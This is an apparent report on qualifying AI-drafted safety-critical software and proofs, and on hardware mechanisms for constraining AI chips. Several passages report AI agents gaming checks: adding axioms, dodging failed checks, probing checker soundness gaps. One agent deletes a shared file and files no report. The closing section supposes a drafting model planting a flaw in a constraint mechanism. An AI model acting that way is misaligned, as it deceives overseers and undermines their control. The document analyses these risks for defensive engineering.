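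A frozen model gives the same answer to the same request, which weakens the objection that AI is "not deterministic". Under DO-178B, only deterministic tools could qualify, meaning tools that produce the same output from the same input in the same environment, and a frozen model meets that definition. The team can also reproduce an old draft exactly, and it doesn't have to repeat its qualification tests every time the vendor releases a new version.

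A tool that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unpredictable on new inputs. Pothon describes how tests of a qualified code generator on representative input files can replace some of the tests of each program it generates. This works because the generator should handle inputs that use the same translation rules in the same way. A frozen AI model might write a correct timer when the requirement says "500 ms" and a faulty one when it says "half a second". Unless engineers know which inputs the model treats alike, they can't tell which other inputs a successful test covers.

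A more promising argument starts from DO-330's original aim, that a tool should be at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. People who read thousands of test logs make mistakes, and a model might make fewer. As with skipping code review, a team would need to test about 3,000 faulty logs without a miss to be 95% confident that the model accepts fewer than one in 1,000. It would be easy to run that trial on a frozen model but hard to collect 3,000 realistic and varied faulty logs. The team would also need a measured error rate for people doing the same job, and such figures are scarce.

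DO-330 doesn't define compliance in terms of miss rates, so the team would have to persuade its certification authority to accept a new kind of evidence. The document does allow some credit for a record of successful use. As Pothon describes it, a team could qualify a verification tool at TQL-5 and record how it performs. If other checks never find anything after the tool has run, the team can propose dropping those checks and use the records to help reach TQL-4. An AI model would have to stay frozen throughout, and by the end it would probably be well behind the best available models.

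### Using AI to write a conventional tool

A team can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the model to write a checking program. Suppose the interlock's testers need to know whether the relay opened on time in 10,000 test runs. A model could read all the logs, or write a short script that compares two timestamps in each log. The script follows fixed rules, so the testers can state its requirements, test it and keep it unchanged for years.

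The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017) explains how DO-330 treats tools used to make other tools. The forum is a user group of the two bodies that publish the standard, and its papers aren't official policy. If the new tool needs only TQL-5, the tools used to make it need no qualification. If it needs TQL-1 to TQL-4, any tool that could put an error into it must be qualified to the same level, unless someone verifies that tool's output. So a team can use an unqualified model to draft the log-checking script, but would need to fully verify an AI-drafted code generator for level A firmware.

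The testers still have to qualify the script. A draft might search each log for a relay that took more than 500 ms to open and report a pass if it finds none. It would then also pass a run in which the relay never opened. The testers should therefore try it on logs with known faults, including a missing event, an empty file and an opening just over the limit.

The same approach works for some of the model's other output. An unqualified model can draft an artifact and a qualified tool can check it, as long as the tool covers every objective the team claims for it. Proof checkers are attractive because they can be small enough for people to examine closely.

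### Tool confidence in cars

Carmakers follow ISO 26262, a functional-safety standard that relies more on the team's own judgment. The team considers whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. If so, it estimates how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the error. If the team has high confidence that the process will do so, the tool is assigned tool confidence level 1 and needs no qualification. Medium confidence gives level 2, and anything less gives level 3.

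At levels 2 and 3, the team can justify using the tool with a record of past use, an assessment of the vendor's development process, validation tests, or evidence that the vendor followed a safety standard. The recommended methods depend partly on the part's safety level.

Because the process can count in the tool's favour, a team could plausibly put an AI drafting tool at level 1 by arguing that engineers review and test everything. The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the review and tests. The best AI reviewer of the Django patches missed nearly half of the wrong ones, so routine testing plus an AI review shouldn't count as high confidence.

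ISO 22440, a draft international standard on AI and functional safety, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026). ELISA is a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

### What EASA and the FAA have said

Most of the aviation authorities' work on AI concerns systems that will operate in aircraft or help run air traffic. Their statements about AI as a development tool are much shorter.

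EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that EASA had yet to respond to public comments on it in September 2026. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a draft of its technical guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user may not be present. An industry standard for AI in aeronautical systems, ED-324/ARP6983, was due at the end of 2026, according to ELISA. A model that helps an engineer write ordinary flight software raises different questions, because only the resulting code goes on the aircraft.

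EASA's clearest statement on tools is one paragraph in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. EASA (2026) says that AI tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the existing DO-330 principle applied to AI. EASA doesn't explain how to qualify a language model, but it warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, so Charrier's interim answer depends on the output actually being checked.

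EASA may issue more guidance on AI tools, but it isn't clear by which route. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows "trustworthy AI tools" as a strand of work separate from EASA's rulemaking and technical guidance, while the agenda for EASA's August 2025 AI conference lists a workshop on the subject under the rulemaking task. EASA's proposed rules exclude AI verification tools that lack independent human checks, according to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, but that is a drone-regulation site's summary and a weak basis for interpreting a legal text.

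The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes the safety of AI from the use of AI for safety. It also suggests in one sentence that applicants could generate certification documents automatically, but this is a prediction about what the technology can do and doesn't commit the FAA to accepting the documents. A separate FAA notice, *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), applied only to the agency's own employees and contractors and was due to expire in March 2026.

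Neither authority appears to have published detailed guidance on qualifying a language model as a development tool. A manufacturer that wants to rely on unchecked AI output would therefore have to use the ordinary DO-330 process or negotiate an alternative.

### AI-written safety arguments

Engineers in many industries write a safety argument, also called an assurance case, to explain why their evidence supports the claim that a system is safe. For the interlock, the main claim might be that the rack always loses power when permission lapses, with timer tests as evidence. A reviewer might object that no test covers service mode. Specialists use the term "defeater" for an objection that undermines the argument.

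The volume of material is a good reason to want help with this work. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an air traffic control system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers faced with so much material may check its presentation and neglect its reasoning.

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for evidence that language models can do either task. They found 14 works, some proposing more than one use. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to find defeaters, and four to turn parts of an argument into formal logic. Only eight included any study of how well the models performed.

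Four of the works quizzed a model about safety arguments, asking, for example, how many elements the usual notation has. The answers are in manuals available online, so a good score mainly shows that the model can recall published material. Six tested whether a model could reproduce part of an argument that people had written. In one, the model had to find defeaters for 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and the researchers reported that it completely identified more than half of those on their list.

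Graydon and Lehman object that the published examples predate the models' training data, so the models may have reproduced them from that data. The examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what real certification involves. They conclude that there was no evidence that the models' performance on these examples carries over to full safety arguments in any field, and that such tools remain experimental.

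They also point out that some of the published "defeaters" are ways for equipment to fail, such as a loss of power. Engineers should already find those in their hazard analysis. A model that lists them again may add little, and a team that uses its list in place of the hazard analysis may be worse off. A plain checklist of common defeaters might help just as much as the model, but the works didn't compare the two.

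Their criticism of the studies is convincing, and using a newer model wouldn't fix a badly designed test. Their broader scepticism is less convincing now. They describe language models as producing text without regard for truth, and give the example of a Google search about safety cases for "PES" (presumably programmable electronic systems), where the AI summary included irrelevant material about masks and gloves. Models have since improved greatly at related engineering work, so a well-designed study today might well find that they write useful arguments.

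Graydon and Lehman also raise a concern that applies however capable the model is. Writing a safety argument forces engineers to think about why their evidence is sufficient. If a model writes the argument, they have to do that thinking while reviewing a finished document. Graydon and Lehman say nobody knows how well people do this, and they call for experiments on people and AI working together.

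In a study that appeared later in 2025, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues tested AI as a reviewer. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, used the rules to write prompts, and gave four models assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found and described some real problems but also invented others and gave advice too general for a developer to use. The researchers conclude that models can assist human reviewers but can't yet replace them.

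The reviews' scores for coherence, usefulness and informativeness do not directly measure how many serious flaws a reviewer missed, which an authority would most need to know before relying on an AI review. A better test would plant realistic flaws in unpublished, full-sized safety cases and compare engineers working alone, engineers with a checklist and engineers with a model.

Companies are building tools for more routine compliance work. Ryan reports that the finalists in an EASA competition in September included Xcert AI, which helps engineers work through certification requirements. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using AI to help with the documents needed to certify new kinds of aircraft engine.

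The rule about checking output also applies to these records. Suppose a model fills in the table that links each interlock requirement to a test, and it matches the service-mode requirement with a test that never lets permission lapse. The table looks complete, and an auditor who samples other rows will find nothing wrong. Unless someone has opened the test and compared it with the requirement, the team has relied on the model to decide that a safety function works.

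## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

A machine-checked proof establishes that a particular description of a circuit or program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. If the checker works correctly, it doesn't matter whether an engineer or an AI model wrote the proof. A team that can't qualify a language model can therefore rely on the checker instead, for the properties it can state and prove. The proof doesn't show that the property is the right one, or that the physical device matches the description.

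### Why the author doesn't have to be reliable

A machine-checkable proof is a long list of small steps. Each step applies one of a fixed set of logical rules to facts that earlier steps established, and the checker confirms that the rule applies. This checking is mechanical, even if finding the steps took great ingenuity. If a model invents a fact or skips a case, some step fails and the checker rejects the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model's tendency to make things up therefore doesn't matter for proofs.

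The trusted base is everything that has to work correctly for the result to hold. It is fairly small in Lean, the system behind many recent AI-written proofs. Lean's high-level proof commands each produce a low-level proof, which a minimal program called the kernel checks. A bug in one of those commands doesn't threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to Lean's manual. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists what users still have to trust: the logic itself, the people who wrote the checker, and the compiler that built it. Anyone who runs a verified Lean program also relies on Lean's compiler and a C compiler.

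Dafny, Frama-C and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) automate more of the proof. They turn the program and its specification into formulas and pass these to a solver, usually accepting its answer without a separate proof to check. The solver, a large and complicated program, therefore becomes part of the trusted base. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver, that could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

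### Model checking, deductive proof and equivalence checking

A model checker explores the states a design can reach and looks for one that breaks the property. If it finds one, it returns the sequence of events that leads there, which is useful for debugging. The interlock's timer and the remembered value of `valid` have only about a million combinations, so a model checker could visit them all. Larger designs have far too many states to list, and some tools then search only up to a limit. A search limited to 1,000 clock ticks would never reach the point where the interlock's timer runs out after a message.

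Zrelli and colleagues checked their drone software's design with SPIN, an exhaustive model checker, and its requirements with Alloy, which searches for counterexamples up to a chosen size. After repairing the requirement about avoidance manoeuvres, they ran Alloy with a size limit of five. It found no counterexample and reported only that the assertion "may be valid".

Deductive proof uses general reasoning instead of visiting states. For example, a loop invariant can help prove that code returns the highest of `n` sensor readings for any number of sensors, but someone has to find the invariants.

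Equivalence checking compares two versions of a circuit. After software has turned the interlock's RTL into logic gates, an equivalence checker can pair the registers in the two versions and prove that the logic feeding each pair always computes the same value. This catches errors in the conversion, but not the stuck-timer fault, which was already in the RTL and so appears in both versions.

### A proof about the interlock

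The property to prove is that whenever permission has been absent for 500 ms, the relay is open at the next clock step. The careful version of the circuit follows these rules at every tick:

- If `valid` has just gone from low to high, set the timer to 0. Otherwise add 1, stopping at 500,000.
- If the timer stood at 500,000, command the relay to open, whatever the power reading or service mode.

The proof needs its own definition of absence, so it uses `age`, the number of ticks since `valid` last rose. `age` exists only in the proof, so the chip doesn't have to store it. The proof must then show that if `age` is at least 500,000, the relay command is "open" on the next tick.

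The proof uses one invariant, that the timer always equals `age` or 500,000, whichever is smaller.

1. At power-up, both numbers start at 500,000, so the invariant is true.
2. Suppose it is true at some tick. If `valid` rises, both numbers become 0. If it doesn't, both go up by 1, except that the timer stops at 500,000. The invariant is still true.
3. So whenever `age` is at least 500,000, the timer is exactly 500,000, and the second rule opens the relay on the next tick.

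The drafted timer, which stays at zero while `valid` is high, fails at step 2. If `valid` stays high for a second tick, `age` goes from 0 to 1 but the timer remains at 0. A simulation would need half a million ticks to show the consequence. The drafted service-mode rule fails at step 3, because it doesn't open the relay when service mode is on.

A small change to the definitions would hide each of these faults. If the engineer had defined absence as `valid` being low, the drafted timer would pass, since a stuck-high wire would count as permission. If the property had included "unless service mode is on", the bracket error would pass. The proof also works if both numbers start at 0, but the rack can then run for half a second after every reset. A fault that reset the chip every 400 ms could keep the rack on indefinitely without permission.

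Many other failures would leave the proof perfectly valid.

| What goes wrong | Why the proof doesn't cover it | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The relay's contacts weld shut | The proof is about the command sent to the relay | A second relay in series, with a sensor that detects welded contacts |
| The clock stops or slows down | The property counts ticks, and at half speed 500,000 ticks take a full second | A separate timer with its own clock |
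| A conversion tool or compiler makes an error | The proof is about the RTL or source code | Equivalence checking for the circuit, and tests or proofs of the compiled firmware |
| The firmware accepts a −1 from the signature library | The property counts every rise of `valid` as permission | A separate proof about the firmware |
| The owners needed a 200 ms limit | The proof takes 500 ms as given | Validation by people who know why the limit exists |

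### When a proof can replace tests in avionics

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a developer use formal analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise call for reviews or tests. The notation used in the analysis must have a mathematically defined meaning. The developer must justify that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

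If the proof is about source code, the developer needs evidence that the compiled program also has the proved property. When a proof replaces tests, measuring which code the tests ran makes little sense, so the developer has to show instead that the analysis fully covers each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or unnecessary code. The developer must always do some testing on the target computer, because a proof about a program can't establish how the real hardware behaves.

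As with other AI-drafted artifacts, the team can qualify the tool that checks the proof instead of the model that wrote it. DO-333 covers only software, so the interlock's timer, a circuit, would come under DO-254.

### How well AI does on benchmarks

AI models have improved quickly at writing proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that at least one model from the GPT-5 generation solved 82.2% of tasks in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The models filled in missing code and proofs and could retry a fixed number of times after seeing the verifier's errors. The success rate was probably highest in Dafny because its solver finds so much of the proof without help.

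*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test in Lean. It has 43 software projects built from real code, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. People reviewed every specification, and agents had 90 minutes per project. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

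Ye and colleagues count a project as solved only if every specification is proved, since any unproved one may leave a bug undetected. The specifications left unproved tended to concern the behaviour of the whole project, and they depended on shared facts that the agent hadn't found. Proofs also took far more text than code. Thirty minutes into a run, GPT-5.5 had typically written 65 lines of code and 883 lines of proof, and it kept adding to the proof.

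In five cases an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. That would be sensible in many programs, but in the interlock a slower signature check could miss the 500 ms deadline and still meet a specification that left out timing. *Vero* also includes few concurrent or timing-dependent programs, so it gives little evidence about races like the one in the interlock's message buffer.

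*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to firmware. VeriFast checks C programs that use pointers and shared memory, and 45 of the study's 303 functions involve concurrency. It needs a lot of guidance, and one function with 16 lines of code took 34 lines of annotations. The study tested ten models on a small sample and the best three on the full set, where 31.4% of the functions passed verification. In a sample of failures, 94% of the errors came from poor knowledge of this kind of verifier, such as its syntax and its rules for memory, and few came from general logic. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now old, and newer models and better documentation should narrow this gap in knowledge.

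A proof can also succeed because the specification requires very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reproduce an earlier method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny. On 164 short problems with ten attempts each, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny checked properties such as termination but not whether the answers were right. The model was copying the earlier method's example prompt, which had no postcondition either, so the result is more a warning about acceptance rates than a measure of the model's ability.

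Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. On the second set, only 7.8% of all attempts succeeded completely.

Specifications for C code have to state which memory a function may change, and this is easy to get subtly wrong. Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026), in *AutoFraming*, describe a function that adds two readings and stores the sum wherever the caller chooses. An earlier AI tool wrote a specification for it, and Frama-C proved that the function fully met that specification. But if the readings are 3 and 5 and the caller stores the sum where the 5 is held, the function copies the 3 over the 5 before adding, so it stores 6 instead of 8. The specification lacked a precondition that the two areas of memory don't overlap.

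Zhou and colleagues extract these memory conditions from the structure of the code and have the model write the rest of the specification. Their method got the conditions right for 92.9% of 84 functions from real systems, compared with about a third for the best earlier method.

### Verified systems of real size

By late 2026, AI agents were also producing proofs about software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers took existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned each one into a theorem that no input of the permitted size can cause a crash. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a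 Russian news report, puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq and says the work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, but a library that quietly returns the wrong answer can still satisfy them, as could interlock firmware that accepts −1.

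Other projects aim at stronger properties. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections in the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof, made with frontier models and expert guidance, that covers the whole run of a compiled Linux program. Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still relies on an accurate mathematical model of the processor's instructions, which is notably hard to build for x86.

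*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a verification of xv6, a small operating system, by many Claude Code agents working in parallel. Their proof has 1.6 million lines of Rocq, too many for anyone to review properly. But most of its specifications cover internal parts, and if two of them conflict, the proof of the main theorem fails. People therefore mainly need to read the main theorem and the definitions it depends on. The interlock's engineers could likewise read the cutoff property closely and leave the internal specifications to the checker.

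These projects are consistent with the *Vero* results. An agent in *Vero* works on its own for 90 minutes, whereas a project like xv6 can run many agents without a fixed time limit and change the code or the plan when a proof gets stuck.

How much human help AI needs also depends heavily on the starting point. AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, says AI wrote and proved code for AES and SHA-256 without human guidance, working from formal specifications by the US National Security Agency. But an AdaCore engineer spent a couple of weeks helping an agent prove much of an existing SPARK program at a less demanding level, partly because the program's structure made proof difficult. At first, the agent tried to avoid fixing the failed checks.

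Formal work can also find bugs without verifying the finished program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of an Anthropic engineer who had Claude Opus 5.5 describe a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from it. The bugs were real, but a proof about such a description applies to the actual code only if the description matches the code.

### Faults outside the proof

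Ten AI agents built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing less than a gigabyte of data returns the original data. A program that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the library needs other theorems as well.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip with 105 million random and hand-made inputs. They exposed no memory errors in the verified code. They did expose a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified. The author of an attack file could trigger either with just 156 bytes.

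Customers can easily overlook which parts of a product a proof covers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries known for their formal verification. The maintainers reply that nobody has found a bug in the verified parts, but even if they are right, users also run the unverified parts.

### Faults in the checkers

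In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI help. According to the developer's account quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's kernel failed to check part of one kind of definition, so it could accept a supposed proof of any statement. The developers released a fix within days.

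A week earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another such fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August, lists five soundness faults, including these two. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a few meaningless lines as a finished proof, this time because of a text-handling function outside the kernel.

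These faults weaken the argument that the author's reliability doesn't matter. An honest mistake is unlikely to hit an obscure gap in the kernel, but an agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work is in effect also searching for gaps. In *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unfinished specifications for cheating, such as adding axioms.

Lean's developers take this seriously. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. It recommends checks of increasing strictness:

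- The marks in the editor show that the kernel has accepted the proof, but they still appear if an earlier result it uses has no proof.
- A command lists every axiom behind the theorem, which exposes missing proofs and invented assumptions.
- A separate program replays the stored proofs through the kernel.
- For the strictest check, a person writes the theorem in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the proof in isolation, replays it and confirms that it proves exactly that theorem.

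People often skip these steps. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that nobody had yet run the checks systematically on the collection. The known mistakes were in papers without Lean code, where a sign error led to three retractions.

Even comparator missed the July fault because it used the same kernel, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges. The natural defence is a second checker written independently by other people. Lean (2026) lists several and notes that disagreements between them expose bugs that none would catch alone. The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on both valid and deliberately invalid proofs.

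Kumar's false proof was a hard test of this defence. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's fault, but it had a different one, and the proof exploited both. The latest version of nanoda had fixed its fault and would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had a clear common-cause error, since it inherited the kernel's fault along with that part of the original code.

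A second checker therefore helps most when its code is separate and up to date. Keeping it up to date is awkward for a team that freezes its tools for years, but DO-330 already requires an analysis of known tool problems, and Lean's release notes describe each fault precisely. The team can also reject proofs that include code for sending definitions straight to the kernel. Only such code could trigger the July fault, and a proof about the interlock's timer doesn't need it.

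## What changes when the artifact is meant to constrain AI?

Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots all want the flight controls to work. But someone, possibly even the hardware's owner, may want a constraint mechanism to fail, and the AI system it constrains might also act against it. Researchers have proposed mechanisms like the interlock for real AI chips, and one simple form, location tracking, is already in commercial use.

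### Proposals for AI hardware

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) called on industry and universities to develop security features for the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Its main example was the secure enclave, an isolated part of a processor that protects a program even when an intruder controls the rest of the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how regulators might use such an enclave. A secure meter on the chip would count its arithmetic operations, and the enclave would sign the count so that an outsider could trust it.

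*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor that checks how the chip is used. The second processor could confirm the chip's approximate location, help evaluate a model without revealing it, or verify how much computation went into training. Its firmware could also enforce rules on the chip.

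*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says the system should be both auditable and highly secure. If it only has to verify claims, it is enough that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. If it has to limit future use, it must also be able to disable the chip permanently before an attacker gets through. A drafting error in the tamper detector could then cause a false alarm that destroys working chips, and no firmware update could restore them.

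*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds that the enclave's secret key must exist nowhere else, since anyone with a copy could forge its reports. It treats formal verification of the enclave as a more ambitious goal. Even ordinary testing by independent researchers was scarce when *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* appeared in 2024, so nobody knew how secure the enclaves on AI chips were in practice.

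Location checks are simpler. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds it the most robust option when combined with physical inspections. The report calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

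### What exists and what the law requires

Most of these proposed systems exist only in part. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that secure enclaves already provide several of the functions, but full on-chip governance isn't yet available for most hardware. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that companies outside the US that rent out Nvidia's chips must now use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, to prove where the chips are.

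Congress hasn't made any such mechanism compulsory. The bill closest to doing so is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by voice vote in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In November, negotiators were still considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. It counts periodic on-site audits as one such mechanism, so the bill could become law without forcing anyone to build anything into a chip.

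The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster also plans a stricter bill under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and that licence would have to be verified before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the interlock than location tracking, which restricts who can hold a chip but not how an AI system running on it behaves.

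### Failures that someone is trying to cause

Safety engineers multiply the failure probabilities of independent parts. If two independent power sensors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading too low, the chance that both do is about one in a million. This calculation doesn't work against an intruder, who will try to change both readings at once. The probability of an attack is also hard to estimate, because it depends on what someone would gain from it.

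An adversary also makes accidental errors more dangerous. A message that makes the interlock's signature library return −1 might almost never occur by chance, but someone who has studied the firmware could produce one at will, even if the drafting model made the mistake innocently.

Aviation has dealt with this since aircraft systems became connected to outside networks. Its safety standards, such as DO-178C, cover errors and breakdowns, so the industry wrote separate security standards. DO-326A sets out the process, DO-356A describes methods, and DO-355A covers security once the aircraft is in service. EASA added information security to its certification requirements for large aeroplanes in 2020. The FAA imposed similar conditions one aircraft design at a time before proposing a general rule in 2024.

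The security process starts from the same hazards as the safety process, but engineers then consider who could reach each connection and what they could do with it. For the interlock, engineers would list the network port that receives permission messages, the service key and the route for firmware updates. They would work out which of these could prevent a cutoff, add protections, and judge whether they are strong enough for the harm at stake.

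DO-356A also calls for refutation, in which evaluators try to defeat the protections by looking for vulnerabilities, sending malformed inputs and attempting break-ins. Requirements-based tests confirm that the interlock does what it should. During refutation, evaluators also search for anything it does that it shouldn't, including behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. After delivery, operators have to protect signing keys, control how software reaches the aircraft and deal with newly discovered weaknesses.

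These standards still fit constraint mechanisms imperfectly. They cover electronic interference caused by people, but not physical attacks. They can also rely on the airline being on the manufacturer's side, whereas a smuggler who owns an AI chip has every reason to defeat its location check and can work on it undisturbed. That is why the proposals call for tamper-proofing against people with unsupervised physical access. The standards also don't cover an AI system acting on its own, since it isn't a human attacker. Engineers would have to add that threat themselves.

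### Dependence on cryptography

A device usually accepts new firmware only if the update carries the maker's digital signature. The interlock's permission messages and the replies to location checks also rely on signatures. If someone learns to forge the signatures, all of these protections fail together. A proof that the firmware checks signatures correctly would still be valid, but forged messages would pass the check.

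AI made this risk more concrete in 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published in July, describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to resist attack by quantum computers, weren't affected.

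This strengthens the case for making the signature algorithm replaceable in a mechanism that has to last for years. A check fixed in silicon can't switch to a new algorithm. If the check can be updated, the update itself must carry a signature that is still sound, so the maker would need to switch before the old algorithm fails.

### Failures that stay hidden

Pilots use the flight controls on every flight, so many faults show up quickly. The interlock might run for years without a real emergency. Aviation also has some equipment that is rarely needed, such as backup valves and fire extinguishers, and uses scheduled checks to find faults in it.

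Suppose the contacts of the interlock's relay weld shut at a constant rate of once in 100 years, and technicians test the cutoff once a year. The chance that the relay has already failed is about 1% just before each test and averages about 0.5% over the year. More frequent tests reduce both figures in proportion. The FAA's 2024 rules give a sense of what is acceptable. If a catastrophe would take two failures, and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probability of the hidden failure can't exceed one in 1,000. To stay within that limit at all times, the technicians would have to test the relay about every five weeks.

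Scheduled tests catch worn parts well, but drafting errors much less well. A technician who stops the permission messages and watches the rack shut down has tested the timer and the relay. An interlock with the stuck-timer fault would pass that test every time, because `valid` isn't stuck during the test. Copies of the interlock also share its drafting errors. If 10,000 racks each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a welded relay, about ten will stay on in an emergency, but if they all have the same timer fault and the emergency triggers it, all 10,000 will stay on.

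The cutoff also gains little of the operating experience that makes airliners' software credible. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, its owners would need about 3,000 uses with no failures. Tests could provide that many, but real emergencies would provide few or none, and the tests are only as good as the engineers' guess about what an emergency will be like.

### Shared errors and shared aims

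The model that drafts a constraint mechanism may be closely related to the system the mechanism is meant to constrain, or even be the same model. Since models often make the same mistakes, this can weaken the mechanism without any bad intent. For example, a model that writes the reporting rules for monitoring firmware will probably leave out actions it considers harmless, and a related model is more likely to take those actions for the same reason. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and filed no report. A monitor drafted by a model with the same idea of tidying up might not flag the deletion.

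A more disturbing possibility is that the drafting model would prefer the mechanism not to work, and plants a flaw in it.

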